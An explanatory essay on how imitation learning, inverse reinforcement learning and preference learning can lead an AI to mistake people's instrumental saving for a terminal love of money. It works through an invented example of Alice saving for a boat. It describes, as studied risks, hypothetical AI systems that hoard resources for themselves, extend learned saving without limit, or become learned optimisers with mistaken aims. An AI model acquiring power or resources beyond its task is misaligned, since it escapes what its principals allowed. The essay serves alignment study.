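# Imitation and assistance: when does misreading why people want resources make an AI seek power?

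## Three ways to learn from a person who gathers resources

Imitation learning is a family of methods for teaching an AI system a skill from examples of someone using it. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues explain in the robotics textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) that engineers use it when showing a task is easier or safer than programming it or letting a machine experiment. In assistance, a related approach, the AI studies a person's behaviour to find out what she is trying to achieve, then helps her achieve it. Both approaches start from what people do, and the same behaviour can come from different motives.

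People spend much of their lives gathering resources, meaning money, materials, computing capacity, influence and other things useful for many ends. They mostly want these things for what they lead to. Paul Christiano's essay *ambitious vs narrow value learning* lists "acquiring resources and other influence in the world" among the goals that humans clearly hold as means. An AI that watches people earn, save and gain influence could still conclude that they want resources for their own sake. This misreading would matter most if it led the AI to seek power itself. Power is the ability to bring about many different outcomes, and an AI seeks it when it acts to increase what it holds or controls. A false belief about what someone wants does not by itself make the believer want the same thing, so the outcome depends on what the AI does with what it has learned.

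### Reward, value and two kinds of goal

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. A *state* describes the situation at one moment, fully enough that knowing the past would add nothing to a forecast of the future. An *action* is something the agent can do in that state. A *policy* assigns an action to each state, or a probability to each possible action. The *reward* is a number for what the agent gains at once, and the *value* of a state is that gain plus everything the agent can expect to collect afterwards. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, a reward $k$ steps away counts $\gamma^k$ times its size. For an agent that follows policy $\pi$ from state $x$, taking action $u_k$ in state $x_k$, the value is

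$$V^{\pi}(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R(x_k, u_k) \;\middle|\; x_0 = x\right]$$

where $R$ is the reward function and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over whatever chance may bring. A state can therefore have a low reward and a high value, as Gammelli and colleagues point out, if it usually leads to states with high rewards.

People also have terminal goals, which they want for their own sake, and instrumental goals, which they want because they lead to something else. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, describe an assistant whose user picks vegetables over ice cream. If she enjoys vegetables, the assistant should cook them more often, but if she prefers ice cream and eats vegetables for her health, it should look for healthier ice cream. Her choice looks the same in both cases. In their notation, the reward function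 expresses only terminal goals, so an instrumental goal raises the value of a state without adding to its reward.

### Alice and her boat

Alice is an invented character, and her numbers come from no study. She earns 1 unit of money a year, saves for three years, buys a boat that costs 3 and is worth 10 to her, and afterwards spends what she earns. Two further assumptions complete the example. A unit that she spends on ordinary things is worth 1 to her, and money in the bank, like a second boat, is worth nothing in itself. With a discount factor of 0.9, and with the simplification that her earnings never stop, her life looks like this:

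| Year | Money in hand | Owns the boat | What she does | Reward | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | no | saves | 0 | 15.39 |
| 2 | 2 | no | saves | 0 | 17.10 |
| 3 | 3 | no | buys the boat | 10 | 19.00 |
| 4 and after | 1 | yes | spends | 1 | 10.00 |

Saving is the right decision for her. Seen from year 1, the boat is two years away and counts for 10 × 0.81 = 8.1, while the ordinary spending she gives up over the three years counts for 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. Money is an instrumental goal for her, and this shows in the value column. In years 1 and 2 she gets no reward, yet her value is higher than it will be once she has the boat and only ordinary spending lies ahead. Her value is highest in the year when she holds the most money, so a learner that confuses value with reward can mistake her for someone who loves money.

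### Copying what Alice does

*An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) divides imitation learning into methods that replicate behaviour directly and methods that recover the objective behind it. Direct replication is called behavioural cloning. It uses a record of states and the action that the demonstrator (the person whose behaviour the AI learns from) took in each. Training adjusts a policy until its predictions match the recorded actions as closely as possible, and the AI then carries out what the policy predicts. An early success was ALVINN, a neural network from Carnegie Mellon University that learned in the late 1980s to turn camera images into driving actions. It had one hidden layer of five units and, according to Osa and colleagues, drove a vehicle across North America. Its training did not require it to estimate where the driver wanted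 to go, or why.

Alice's record would be the table without its last two columns. A policy cloned from it and given its own bank account would save for two years and buy a boat in the third, because Alice did so in those states. It would buy the boat even though doing so would add nothing to its own score.

Behavioural cloning learns its mapping "without explicitly modeling the reward function", as Gammelli and colleagues put it. There is then no explicit belief about Alice's values that could be mistaken, so "misreading" here has to mean acting wrongly in states that the record does not cover. Suppose that the record ends after year 2. It then holds two instances of saving, which fit the rule "save until the boat is affordable" just as well as the rule "always save". If the clone has 3 units and a boat is for sale, but it keeps saving at 3 units and then at 4 and 5, it acts like a person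 who wants money for its own sake. In that behavioural sense it has misread Alice. A large network that predicts people well may also represent their motives internally, but cloning does not require this, and an observer would need evidence from inside the network to establish it.

### Taking over her reward

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from the same kind of record and looks for a reward function that would explain it. The textbook by Gammelli and colleagues compares the two methods on a robot that has to cross a city quickly. A clone learns to turn right at a certain intersection and can fail at intersections the expert never visited. With IRL, the robot could learn that the expert favours roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, and apply that preference on streets new to both of them.

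IRL itself produces only a reward function. The usual next step is to train a policy that maximises it. An easily overlooked choice at this step is whether the AI pursues the inferred reward with itself in the human's place. If it does, it has an adopted reward, which is a reward that it inferred from somebody else and now optimises as its own.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes an obvious flaw in having a robot observe people, learn their reward function and act on it. Human behaviour, especially in the morning, often conveys a desire for coffee, and a robot can learn this with inverse reinforcement learning, "but we don't want the robot to want coffee!" The robot in this example correctly infers that people want coffee, and its only error is to adopt their reward function as its own.

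The same holds for Alice. Suppose the AI infers her reward exactly: 10 for the boat, 1 for each unit of ordinary spending, and nothing for money in the bank. If it adopts this reward and has an income like hers, it saves up and buys itself a boat. It has read her correctly but still gathered resources for itself and spent them on something that does her no good. In symbols, Alice's reward is $R(h_{\text{Alice}})$, where $h_{\text{Alice}}$ stands for what she holds and does with it, and the adopted reward is $R(h_{\text{AI}})$, the same function applied to what the AI holds and does with it. Adoption and the misreading are therefore separate faults, and a system can have either without the other.

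In much of robotics, robots adopt inferred rewards without harm. Osa and colleagues cite a four-legged robot whose designers recovered a reward for good footsteps from expert demonstrations, so that the robot could plan its steps on different terrain. That reward concerned the robot's own feet, so adopting it did not mean taking on a human's interests. The difficulty arises when the reward refers to the demonstrator's own appetite or bank account.

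### Raising her reward for her

To solve the coffee problem, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose giving the robot one fixed objective, to optimise reward for the human. Learning about her then changes how well the robot can pursue that objective, but not the objective itself. They cast this as a game in which a human and a robot both receive the human's reward, which only the human knows at the start. They called it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), and many later papers call it an assistance game. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) still has both players act to achieve the human's objective, which only the human knows at first. Conn (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence and the King Midas Problem*, retells the coffee case for general readers. The robot watches the morning routine, discovers how much coffee matters ("not to itself, of course"), and makes some for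 the person without being asked.

An assistant of this kind starts with an assumption about what the human might want and observes her behaviour in an environment where both of them act. From this it assigns probabilities to possible reward functions, then acts to raise her expected reward. Suppose it has understood Alice correctly and, like her, earns 1 unit a year. It gives her its earnings, so she has 2 units in the first year and 4 in the second. She gets her boat a year early, and the assistant ends up without one.

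Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) stress in *AssistanceZero* that assistance is very different from copying. An assistant's actions should complement the user's, whereas a program that merely completes her work predicts or replaces her actions. They built an assistance game in Minecraft, a video game about building with blocks, in which the assistant does not know what house the player wants to build. It watches the player outline a foundation and then digs it out. Participants judged it considerably more helpful than an assistant that had learned mainly by imitation.

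Assistance games remain the less common approach. According to Laidlaw and colleagues, the dominant way to train general AI assistants begins with pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, which teach a model to predict text and reproduce example answers. In the next stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate the model's responses, and the model is trained to increase a reward learned from those judgements. The system therefore learns first to imitate people and then to optimise a reward inferred from them. This second stage is not exactly the same as adopting a person's own reward, because the raters score the assistant's conduct rather than demonstrate what they want for themselves. Real systems can thus combine elements of the three arrangements, so a label such as "imitation" or "assistance" is not enough to determine how a system behaves.

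### What decides each case

What the misreading leads to turns on three questions: what did the AI learn, whose holdings count, and how hard does it optimise?

The AI may have learned a set of actions, a single reward function, or probabilities over several reward functions. A clone that always saves has a bad habit, which need not extend to other ways of getting money. A reward function that rewards money in the bank is a more general error, because it applies wherever money can be had. An assistant that gives an 80 per cent probability to Alice wanting money in the bank for its own sake is also wrong about her, but it still gives the correct reading some probability, so what she does in year 3 can change its estimate.

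The holder is the party whose resources the reward function counts. Observation alone may not identify the holder. In Alice's record, the person who acts always owns the money, so "money for Alice" and "money for whoever is acting" fit the data equally well, and the designer has to choose between them. In an office-supplies example from the 2016 paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the state counts the paperclips and staples that the human owns, so whatever the robot makes is added to her stock. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell lays down the principle that the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences. In an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, he says this makes it unnecessary to command a robot separately to preserve itself, as Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics do, because a machine that serves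 people already has their benefit as a reason to keep working. Under the same principle, money in the machine's account would count only so far as people gain from it.

The size of the error depends on the remaining question, how hard the AI optimises. A clone tends to copy its demonstrator's amounts and methods closely, so one that wrongly keeps saving puts away about 1 unit a year, as Alice did. An optimiser searches for whatever scores highest, including plans no human has tried, and it may be able to do far more than the human. In the office-supplies example, the human can make 2 items in her turn, while the robot can make 50 of each kind or 90 of one. If such an optimiser treats each further unit of money as a gain in itself, it has no reason to stop at 3 units, or to keep to an income of 1 a year if it can find a larger one.

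## How a learner comes to read resources as valued for themselves

A learned reward can come to value money for itself in two ways. A person's recorded behavior may fit several motives equally well, and the learner may settle on the wrong one. Or the learner may start from a wrong assumption about how people choose, and then more data only makes it more confident in the wrong answer.

### What Alice's saving reveals

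Suppose that Alice, who is saving for her boat, might also enjoy having money. Let $m$ be the reward she gets for each unit she carries over from one year to the next. In the original example, $m$ is zero. A unit she never spends brings her $m$ every year, which adds up to $10m$ at her discount factor of 0.9, while the same unit spent on ordinary things brings her 1. She therefore hoards her everyday income only if $m$ is above 0.1. Putting off the boat by a year reduces its discounted reward from 10 to 9, but lets her carry over 3 units, which brings her $3m$. So she goes without the boat only if $m$ is above one third.

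| Reward for each unit carried over ($m$) | Years 1 and 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | saves | buys the boat | spends |
| 0.05 | saves | buys the boat | spends |
| 0.2 | saves | buys the boat | saves |
| 0.5 | saves | saves | saves |

The first two years fit "Alice wants a boat" and "Alice likes holding money" equally well. Year 3 distinguishes the miser in the bottom row from the top two rows, but those two agree for the rest of her life, even though in one of them she wants money for its own sake.

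The two Alices would behave differently if prices rose permanently, so that a unit bought only 0.4 worth of ordinary enjoyment. The Alice with $m = 0.05$ would keep her money, since keeping it is worth 0.5 to her, while the Alice with $m = 0$ would go on spending.

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) characterise the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. The set is usually large, and it is never empty because a reward that is the same in every state makes all policies score equally well. Martin notes in the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that any positive multiple of a reward that fits the policy also fits.

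The condition behind this result explains why means and ends are so easy to confuse. If the reward depends only on the present state, it is the same whichever action the person takes, and it drops out of the comparison between actions. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, another set of slides, derives what remains. A policy $\pi$ is optimal exactly when, in every state $s$ and for every alternative action $a$,

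$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, \pi(s))\, V^{\pi}(s') \;\geq\; \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, V^{\pi}(s')$$

where $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from $s$ to the next state $s'$. Only the values of the next states appear. Alice's decision to save is thus direct evidence that having 2 units next year is worth more to her than having 1. Whether that worth lies in the money or in something further on is a separate matter, and the learner has to work it out from the rest of her behaviour and from what it knows about her world.

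How much this ambiguity matters depends on why the preferences are being inferred. Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that someone who uses IRL only to reproduce behaviour need not care whether the inferred preferences match the demonstrator's real ones, as long as they help with the copying. But the match is essential for someone trying to learn what the demonstrator wants.

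### Differences in reward that never show

Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Engineers often add extra rewards to speed up a program's learning, a practice called reward shaping, and Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which additions leave the best policy as it was. Take any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number, the potential, to each state, and replace the reward $r$ for moving from $s$ to $s'$ by

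$$r'(s, a, s') = r(s, a, s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over the agent's whole lifetime, the added terms cancel in pairs. The agent gains $\gamma\Phi(s')$ when it enters a state and loses $\Phi(s')$ when it leaves one step later, and discounting the loss by that one step makes the two equal. Only the starting state's potential remains, as the term $-\Phi(s_0)$, and no later action can change it.

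Let $\Phi$ be the money that Alice has in hand. Her first year of saving then earns a reward of 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8, and her second earns 0.7. Buying the boat earns 7.9 instead of 10, because she spends her savings, and each later year earns 0.9 instead of 1. Alice appears to enjoy getting richer, but the lower rewards from the boat purchase onward more than offset what she gains by saving. Her total from year 1 is 14.39, exactly 1 less than before, and the total for any other plan would also fall by exactly 1.

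A learner that allows rewards for transitions cannot tell from optimal behaviour which of these two functions is Alice's, however many environments it sees her in. It does not need to tell them apart, because an agent that optimises either one with the same discount factor will act the same way.

The misreading is a different kind of error. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the reward, apart from positive rescaling, can lead to a policy that is worse under the original reward in some environment. A reward of $m$ for every unit carried over is such a change, since Alice collects it each year and it is never subtracted later. In her own circumstances, an $m$ of 0.05 happens to make no difference. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the 1999 result by characterising all the changes that preserve the optimal policies in a given task, and connects this to earlier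 findings that data from several tasks reduce the ambiguity. Behaviour can therefore reveal a fondness for money in principle, if the learner sees the person in enough different situations and knows how she plans.

### When the learner does not know how people plan

That last proviso is demanding. To infer from Alice's saving that she wants a boat, the learner has to assume that she looks ahead, and what it infers depends on how far ahead it thinks she looks. Saving for three years makes sense only if the boat's worth $b$ satisfies $\gamma^2 b > 1 + \gamma + \gamma^2$, where the right-hand side is the ordinary spending she gives up. At her true discount factor of 0.9, a boat worth 3.35 would be enough. A learner that took her factor to be 0.5 would have to conclude that the boat was worth more than 7 to her. At 0.3 it would have to be worth more than 15.4, and at 0.1 more than 111. At zero,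 she would care only about the present year, so no boat could explain her behaviour and the learner would have to conclude that she likes saving.

Underestimating a person's foresight thus pushes the learner towards treating her means as ends, and other wrong assumptions could do the same. Skalse and Abate point out that most work on IRL assumes that people discount later rewards at a constant rate and are indifferent to risk, and that research on human behaviour contradicts both assumptions. If somebody saves against a bad year because she fears risk, a learner that assumes she is indifferent to it would mistake her for somebody who enjoys a large balance.

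Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that the learner could not work out the person's way of planning from the same record. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns a reward function into a policy and includes all her biases and limits. The learner knows the policy $\pi$ perfectly and looks for pairs with $p(R) = \pi$. Every reward function is part of at least one such pair, because one possible planner produces $\pi$ regardless of the reward.

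Armstrong and Mindermann find that the usual answer to such a difficulty, preferring the simplest explanation, does not rule out some absurd pairs. They measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. One absurd pair combines a planner that ignores the reward with a reward of zero everywhere. Another combines a greedy planner, which always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else. A short program can build either pair from the policy, so no pair that fits the policy can be much simpler. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward gives another pair of similar length, in which Alice hates boats and is perfectly incompetent at avoiding them.

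The greedy pair is the purest form of the misreading, because it treats everything Alice does as valued for itself. In that account, she saves in year 1 because saving is worth 1 to her that year, saves again in year 2 for the same reason, and buys a boat in year 3 because that is worth 1.

The theorem holds only for a "reasonable" programming language, because what counts as a short program depends on the language. The claim that the sensible pair is more complex than the absurd ones is a conjecture, based on how much detail an accurate account of human bias would need. The paper also does not conclude that the task is hopeless. People often agree about one another's motives, so they must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone, and a designer can give an AI similar ones. Even the modest assumption that people plan a few years ahead would rule out the greedy pair,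 but someone has to build it into the AI.

### Choices that depend on what comes next

A system can learn its reward from a person's comparisons, as in RLHF, where the person may compare two answers or two short clips of behaviour. The standard method for learning from these comparisons can itself make the system misread why people want resources, even with plenty of data.

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, start from the observation that people judge a clip partly by where it leaves off. Someone who compares two stretches of a chess game will often prefer the one in which the opponent loses the queen. She does not care about the queen as such, but she expects the capture to help win the game. In their model, the score of a clip is the reward collected along the way plus the value of the state in which it ends. For a clip $h$ that runs through the states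 $s_0, \ldots, s_T$, the score is

$$G(h) = r(s_0) + r(s_1) + \cdots + r(s_{T-1}) + V(s_T)$$

and the person picks $h$ over a second clip $h'$, which runs through $s'_0, \ldots, s'_{T'}$, with probability

$$p_{\text{human}}(h, h') = \sigma\big(G(h) - G(h')\big)$$

where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns a difference in score into a probability. Equal scores give 50 per cent, and a lead of 2 gives 88 per cent.

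The standard learner uses a simpler formula, which Paul Christiano and others popularised in 2017. It assumes that people add up rewards and look no further:

$$p_{\text{learner}}(h, h') = \sigma\left(\sum_{t=0}^{T} \hat r(s_t) - \sum_{t=0}^{T'} \hat r(s'_t)\right)$$

Here $\hat r$ is the reward function that the learner adjusts until its predictions fit the choices, and the sum includes the last state of each clip. The formula has no term for what happens after the clip ends, so if the person cares about that, the learner represents her concern in $\hat r$ as a reward for the last state.

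Alice's table in the previous section provides an example if each row is treated as a state with the reward and value given there. Alice chooses between two versions of her first year, both starting with 1 unit and no boat. In one she ends up with 2 units, and in the other she loses her savings and ends up with 1. She gains no reward while holding either sum, but the values of the two end states are 17.10 and 15.39. Because of this difference of 1.71, she picks the first version about 85 per cent of the time. The learner cannot attribute this clear preference to a future boat, so it infers that a year with 2 units is 1.71 more rewarding than a year with 1.

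Marklund and colleagues turn this into a theorem. It has three main conditions, besides the assumption that the person chooses in the way Marklund and Van Roy describe:

- Each comparison is between two single steps that start from the same state.
- The comparisons link all the states, so that a chain of them leads from any state to any other.
- The learner has unlimited data and finds the reward function that fits them best.

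Under these conditions, the learned reward $\hat r$ equals the person's value function $V$ plus a constant.

In the proof, the reward at $s_0$ cancels because both steps start there, so the person prefers ending in $s_1$ to ending in $s'_1$ with probability $\sigma(V(s_1) - V(s'_1))$. The learner's formula gives $\sigma(\hat r(s_1) - \hat r(s'_1))$. With unlimited data, the best fit makes these probabilities equal. Since $\sigma$ never gives the same output for two different inputs, the differences $V(s_1) - V(s'_1)$ and $\hat r(s_1) - \hat r(s'_1)$ must also be equal. Adding such differences along a chain of comparisons extends the result to every pair of states. The true reward $r$ affects the result only through $V$.

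### Degrees of conflation

Longer clips contain more states, whose rewards do affect the choice, so the learner then recovers some mixture of reward and value. Marklund and colleagues call this conflation and give it an exact definition. A learned reward $\hat r$ conflates $r$ with the optimal value function $V_*$ if there are a positive number $c$, a number $k$, and a $\beta$ greater than 0 and at most 1, such that

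$$c\,\hat r + k = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta\,V_*$$

The numbers $c$ and $k$ are there because stretching a reward function or shifting it by a constant does not change which policies it favours. The degree of conflation, $\beta$, is the share that value has in the mixture, and the theorem describes the extreme case of $\beta = 1$. The paper measures value without discounting, as the total by which future rewards exceed or fall short of their long-run average. Alice's discounted values will do to show the effect:

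| Alice's state | Reward | Value | Learned reward, $\beta$ = 0.1 | Learned reward, $\beta$ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit, no boat | 0 | 15.39 | 1.54 | 7.70 |
| 2 units, no boat | 0 | 17.10 | 1.71 | 8.55 |
| 3 units, buys the boat | 10 | 19.00 | 10.90 | 14.50 |
| 1 unit, owns the boat | 1 | 10.00 | 1.90 | 5.50 |

At a $\beta$ of 0.1, the learned reward still values the states in nearly the right proportions, but it also gives money in the bank a reward of its own. Once $\beta$ passes about 0.12, a year of holding 2 units scores higher than a year of ordinary life after buying the boat, and by 0.5 it scores much higher. The learned reward then describes someone who is happiest on the way to her goal, or at the moment of reaching it, and who finds life rather flat afterwards. Even the reward learned at 0.1 deserves some suspicion, because an agent optimising it can direct its effort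 wherever reward is easiest to collect.

Experiments give decent evidence that value leaks into learned rewards. Marklund and Van Roy point to 2017 experiments by Christiano and others, in which the learned reward functions reflected rewards that people anticipated as well as rewards already received. Marklund and colleagues, in a paper published in the proceedings of the AAAI conference on AI in March 2026, cite later work on Atari video games with the same pattern. These results are not evidence for the exact formula, and Marklund and colleagues say their definition is probably too strict to hold in real settings. They expect anticipation to influence the learned reward heavily without the result being a neat weighted average.

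### Scoring moves instead of situations

A neighbouring result sounds much more reassuring. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, study the same standard learner but suppose that people judge clips by regret, meaning how far the decisions in a clip fall short of the best ones available. They show that the learner then recovers an approximation of the optimal advantage function,

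$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$$

where $Q^*(s,a)$ is what the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ now and acts optimally from then on. The advantage is zero for the best action in each state and negative for every other. An agent that mistakes it for the reward can do no better than zero anywhere, and it gets zero by taking the best action every time, so the exact function preserves the optimal policies. It is also a shaped reward in the sense of Ng and colleagues, with the value function itself as the potential.

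For Alice, saving in year 1 has an advantage of 0, and spending her unit has an advantage of −0.54. In year 3, buying the boat has an advantage of 0, and keeping the money has an advantage of −1. A learner that fits these values learns a good deal of instrumental reasoning without learning to prefer hoarding.

These similar mistakes have very different results because the learner scores different things in each case. The two models of human choice are closely related. For clips that start in the same state and involve no chance, regret is the value of that state minus the score used by Marklund and Van Roy, so both models rank the clips identically. But Knox and colleagues let the learner score an action in a state, and that score takes into account what the agent already had. In the theorem of Marklund and colleagues, the learner can only score states. It therefore rewards Alice for being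 rich, which she can go on being year after year, whereas an advantage function would reward her for making a sensible move towards the boat.

The reassurance is also weaker for real learners, which only approximate the advantage, so the highest score in a state may come out above or below zero. Knox and colleagues tested this on small simulated grid worlds, where such errors could bias an agent for or against ever finishing its task, depending on whether some closed loop of actions had a positive total score. They advise using the advantage directly to pick actions rather than treating it as a reward.

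Marklund and Van Roy propose a different repair, in which the learner fits a reward function and a value function together, using the first of the two choice formulas. They prove, under two axioms about how preferences over clips relate to preferences over whole futures, that in any pair of functions that fits the person's choices, the reward function expresses her long-run preferences, even if her beliefs about the world are mistaken. In a simulation, two artificial people wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a five-by-five grid, but one of them believed that the robot could leave through a wall and reappear on the opposite side. Their choices differed, but the learner recovered the same reward from both. It needed roughly 15,000 comparisons to reduce the average error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and more when value weighed more heavily in the choices. Learning went faster when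 both clips ended in the same state, because the value terms then cancel.

That trick fits the problem of money rather well, because when two clips leave Alice equally rich, the learner can infer from her choice between them what she enjoys apart from being rich. The demonstration was small, though, and used simulated people who chose by the same formula that the learner assumed.

### A number cannot hold a reason

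de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, traces the trouble to the way researchers write down what people want. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome. It can record that Miriam, his example, puts a high value on being vaccinated and a high value on not having the flu. It has no place for the fact that she wants the vaccination because of the flu. An AI that sees her get the injection may then infer that she finds being vaccinated rewarding, and it will have no route from there to her wish to stay healthy.

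His alternative is to represent the links. In simplified form, the value of an outcome $o$ is

$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_{i} \text{Impact}(o, x_i)$$

where $r(o)$ is what the outcome is worth in itself, and $\text{Impact}(o, x_i)$ is the difference that $o$ makes, in the person's own estimate, to the expected value from a further outcome $x_i$. If Miriam were immune to the flu anyway, the vaccination would have no impact and she would have no reason to want it. For Alice's savings, $r(o)$ is zero and the whole of their value comes through the boat. An AI that knew this would expect her to lose interest in saving if boats went off the market.

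The charge is fair against a bare utility function and describes the comparison learner above quite well, but it goes somewhat too far against inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) in general. An IRL algorithm that includes a model of the world and assumes that people plan can represent Miriam as someone who values only the absence of flu and gets vaccinated to avoid it. It fails when its model lacks the link between vaccination and flu, or when it underestimates her foresight. Money is difficult on both counts because it has so many uses, often including some its owner hasn't thought of yet. A learner whose model leaves out boats, retirement and the fear of illness can attach a reward only to the bank balance.

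### Do people want money for itself?

Some psychologists would say that people do partly like money for itself, which we have so far treated as a learner's error. Stephen Lea and Paul Webley argued in 2006 that money motivates people both as a tool, valued for what it can buy, and as a drug, which acts on motives that evolved for other purposes and gives satisfaction without the benefit those motives once served. They did not think the tool account could explain everything people do about money. Marklund and colleagues discuss a related idea from research on evolved rewards, that the desires for food and for play seem to be built in, although they serve genetic fitness only indirectly. A person can therefore value something for its own sake even if the desire for it evolved as a means to something else.

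In a 2013 experiment by Christopher Hsee and colleagues, people could earn chocolates by interrupting pleasant music with an unpleasant noise. They could eat the chocolates afterwards but could not take any away, and those who could earn quickly earned many more than they then ate. The researchers called this overearning and explained it mainly as mindless: people kept earning until they were tired of it, without asking how much they could use. On that explanation, the participants planned badly and gained nothing from the surplus. An observer who watched only the earning could not have distinguished this from a love of accumulation, which is the difficulty that Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

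An assistant should therefore not assume with certainty that people place no value on money itself. In de Font-Reaulx's formula, $r(o)$ for money may well be above zero, and it probably varies a good deal from one person to another. Suppose that Alice gets a reward of 0.05 a year from each unit she carries over. The value of her position rises by 1.67 between the first unit and the second, and a learner that mistakes value for reward attributes the whole rise to her valuing money for itself. The learner is right that she values money for itself, but it overestimates how much by a factor of more than thirty.

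## What a cloned policy does with the resource-gathering it has copied

A clone of Alice copies her saving without learning what she was saving for. If its designer gives it an income and a bank account, it gathers resources for itself, in the sense that its balance goes up, even when it has copied her perfectly. Misreading why she saves can only change how much it gathers and whether it ever stops.

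### The cloning objective

A cloned policy $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ gives a probability to each action $a$ in each state $s$, where $\theta$ stands for the adjustable numbers inside the model. From a record of $N$ states and actions, training looks for the $\theta$ that makes the recorded actions most probable:

$$\max_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$$

Each term is zero if the policy was certain of the recorded action, and it falls without limit as the probability of that action approaches zero. A clone that gives saving a probability of 0.9 in each of Alice's first two years scores −0.21 in total, and one that gives it 0.99 scores −0.02. The sum does not depend on how much money the clone has, so getting richer cannot improve its score.

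A policy that fits well also reproduces how often people take each action. Suppose the record covers 100 people with Alice's income, of whom 95 buy the boat when they have 3 units and 5 hoarders never buy one. The best-fitting policy buys at 3 units with probability 0.95. Only the hoarders ever have 4 units and no boat, so in that state the policy always saves. If 100 clones choose their actions at random with these probabilities, about 5 will become hoarders, as in the original group.

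The designer still has to choose whether to connect the policy to Alice's account, where it works as a savings plan for her, or to an account of its own, where the AI itself holds the resources.

### Where the two readings part

Alice's first two years fit both readings of her, so policies built on either reading act the same way in the recorded states and get the same perfect score. In those states, it makes no practical difference which policy the clone resembles. The objective has no term for states outside the record, so what the clone does there depends on how its model extends the pattern.

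A very simple clone shows how this can go wrong. It computes a score $z = w \times \text{money} + b$ and saves with probability $\sigma(z)$, where $\sigma$ is the same function that turned scores into probabilities for the comparison learner. Both $w$ and $b$ start at zero, so at first the clone is as likely to save as not. One training step of size 1 on Alice's two saving years raises $w$ to 1.5 and $b$ to 1, with this result:

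| Money in hand | In the record? | Score $z$ | Probability of saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 2.5 | 92.4% |
| 2 | yes | 4.0 | 98.2% |
| 3 | no | 5.5 | 99.6% |
| 4 | no | 7.0 | 99.9% |

The clone becomes more likely to save as it gets richer, even though the record contains no example of hoarding. Training raised $w$ because saving coincided with having more money in both examples, and the effect continues past the end of the record. By year 10 this clone will almost certainly have 10 units and no boat, whereas Alice will have her boat and have spent 7 units on ordinary things.

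The clone may save money only out of habit, even though it looks like a miser. If its bank closed, somebody who loved money would look for another bank, whereas a clone that had only learned to pay a unit into one particular account might keep trying to pay it in. Its designer could test this by closing the account, and a clone that then found new ways to get money would be more worrying.

A large language model is better placed than this toy model because its training data describes many people who saved for something and then bought it, which would cover situations like year 3 of Alice's life. The situations the data doesn't cover are more extreme, involving sums of money or kinds of influence that none of the model's demonstrators had.

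### Small mistakes and new situations

A clone can also reach unfamiliar situations through its own mistakes. Suppose it has seen Alice buy her boat but fails to buy one in 1 case out of 100. When it fails, it has 4 units, which Alice never had, and no example of how to return to a familiar situation.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, describe a 2010 result by Ross and Bagnell on how such errors build up. If a clone errs at a rate of $\varepsilon$ per action in the demonstrator's own states, the bound on its errors over a run of $T$ steps is $T^2\varepsilon$, because the first error can come at any of the $T$ steps and can spoil all the steps that follow. With one error per thousand actions and 30 steps, the bound is 0.9 errors, compared with 0.03 if each error stayed isolated. Ross and Bagnell also found a training method that lowers the bound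 to $T\varepsilon$ in environments where the learner can more or less recover from an error.

Most such errors have nothing to do with money, and many would leave the clone poorer. They lead to hoarding only if the clone happens to extend its pattern toward gathering more, as the simple clone above did.

### A planner that has lost its limits

A more capable imitator might fail by planning toward the wrong aims. Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, starts from the idea that a flexible model with a preference for simple explanations will imitate human decisions by approximating the process behind them, which involves planning. Because the approximation won't be exact, the imitator could end up with a planning process whose aims differ from the human's, and such a process would probably have instrumental goals. In his example, a person plans only a limited number of steps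 ahead, or has a utility with an upper limit, and an AI infers the same planning without the limit.

Krueger thinks this makes imitation especially likely to produce mesa-optimization. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues coined the term in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) for when a learned model, such as a neural network, is itself an optimiser.

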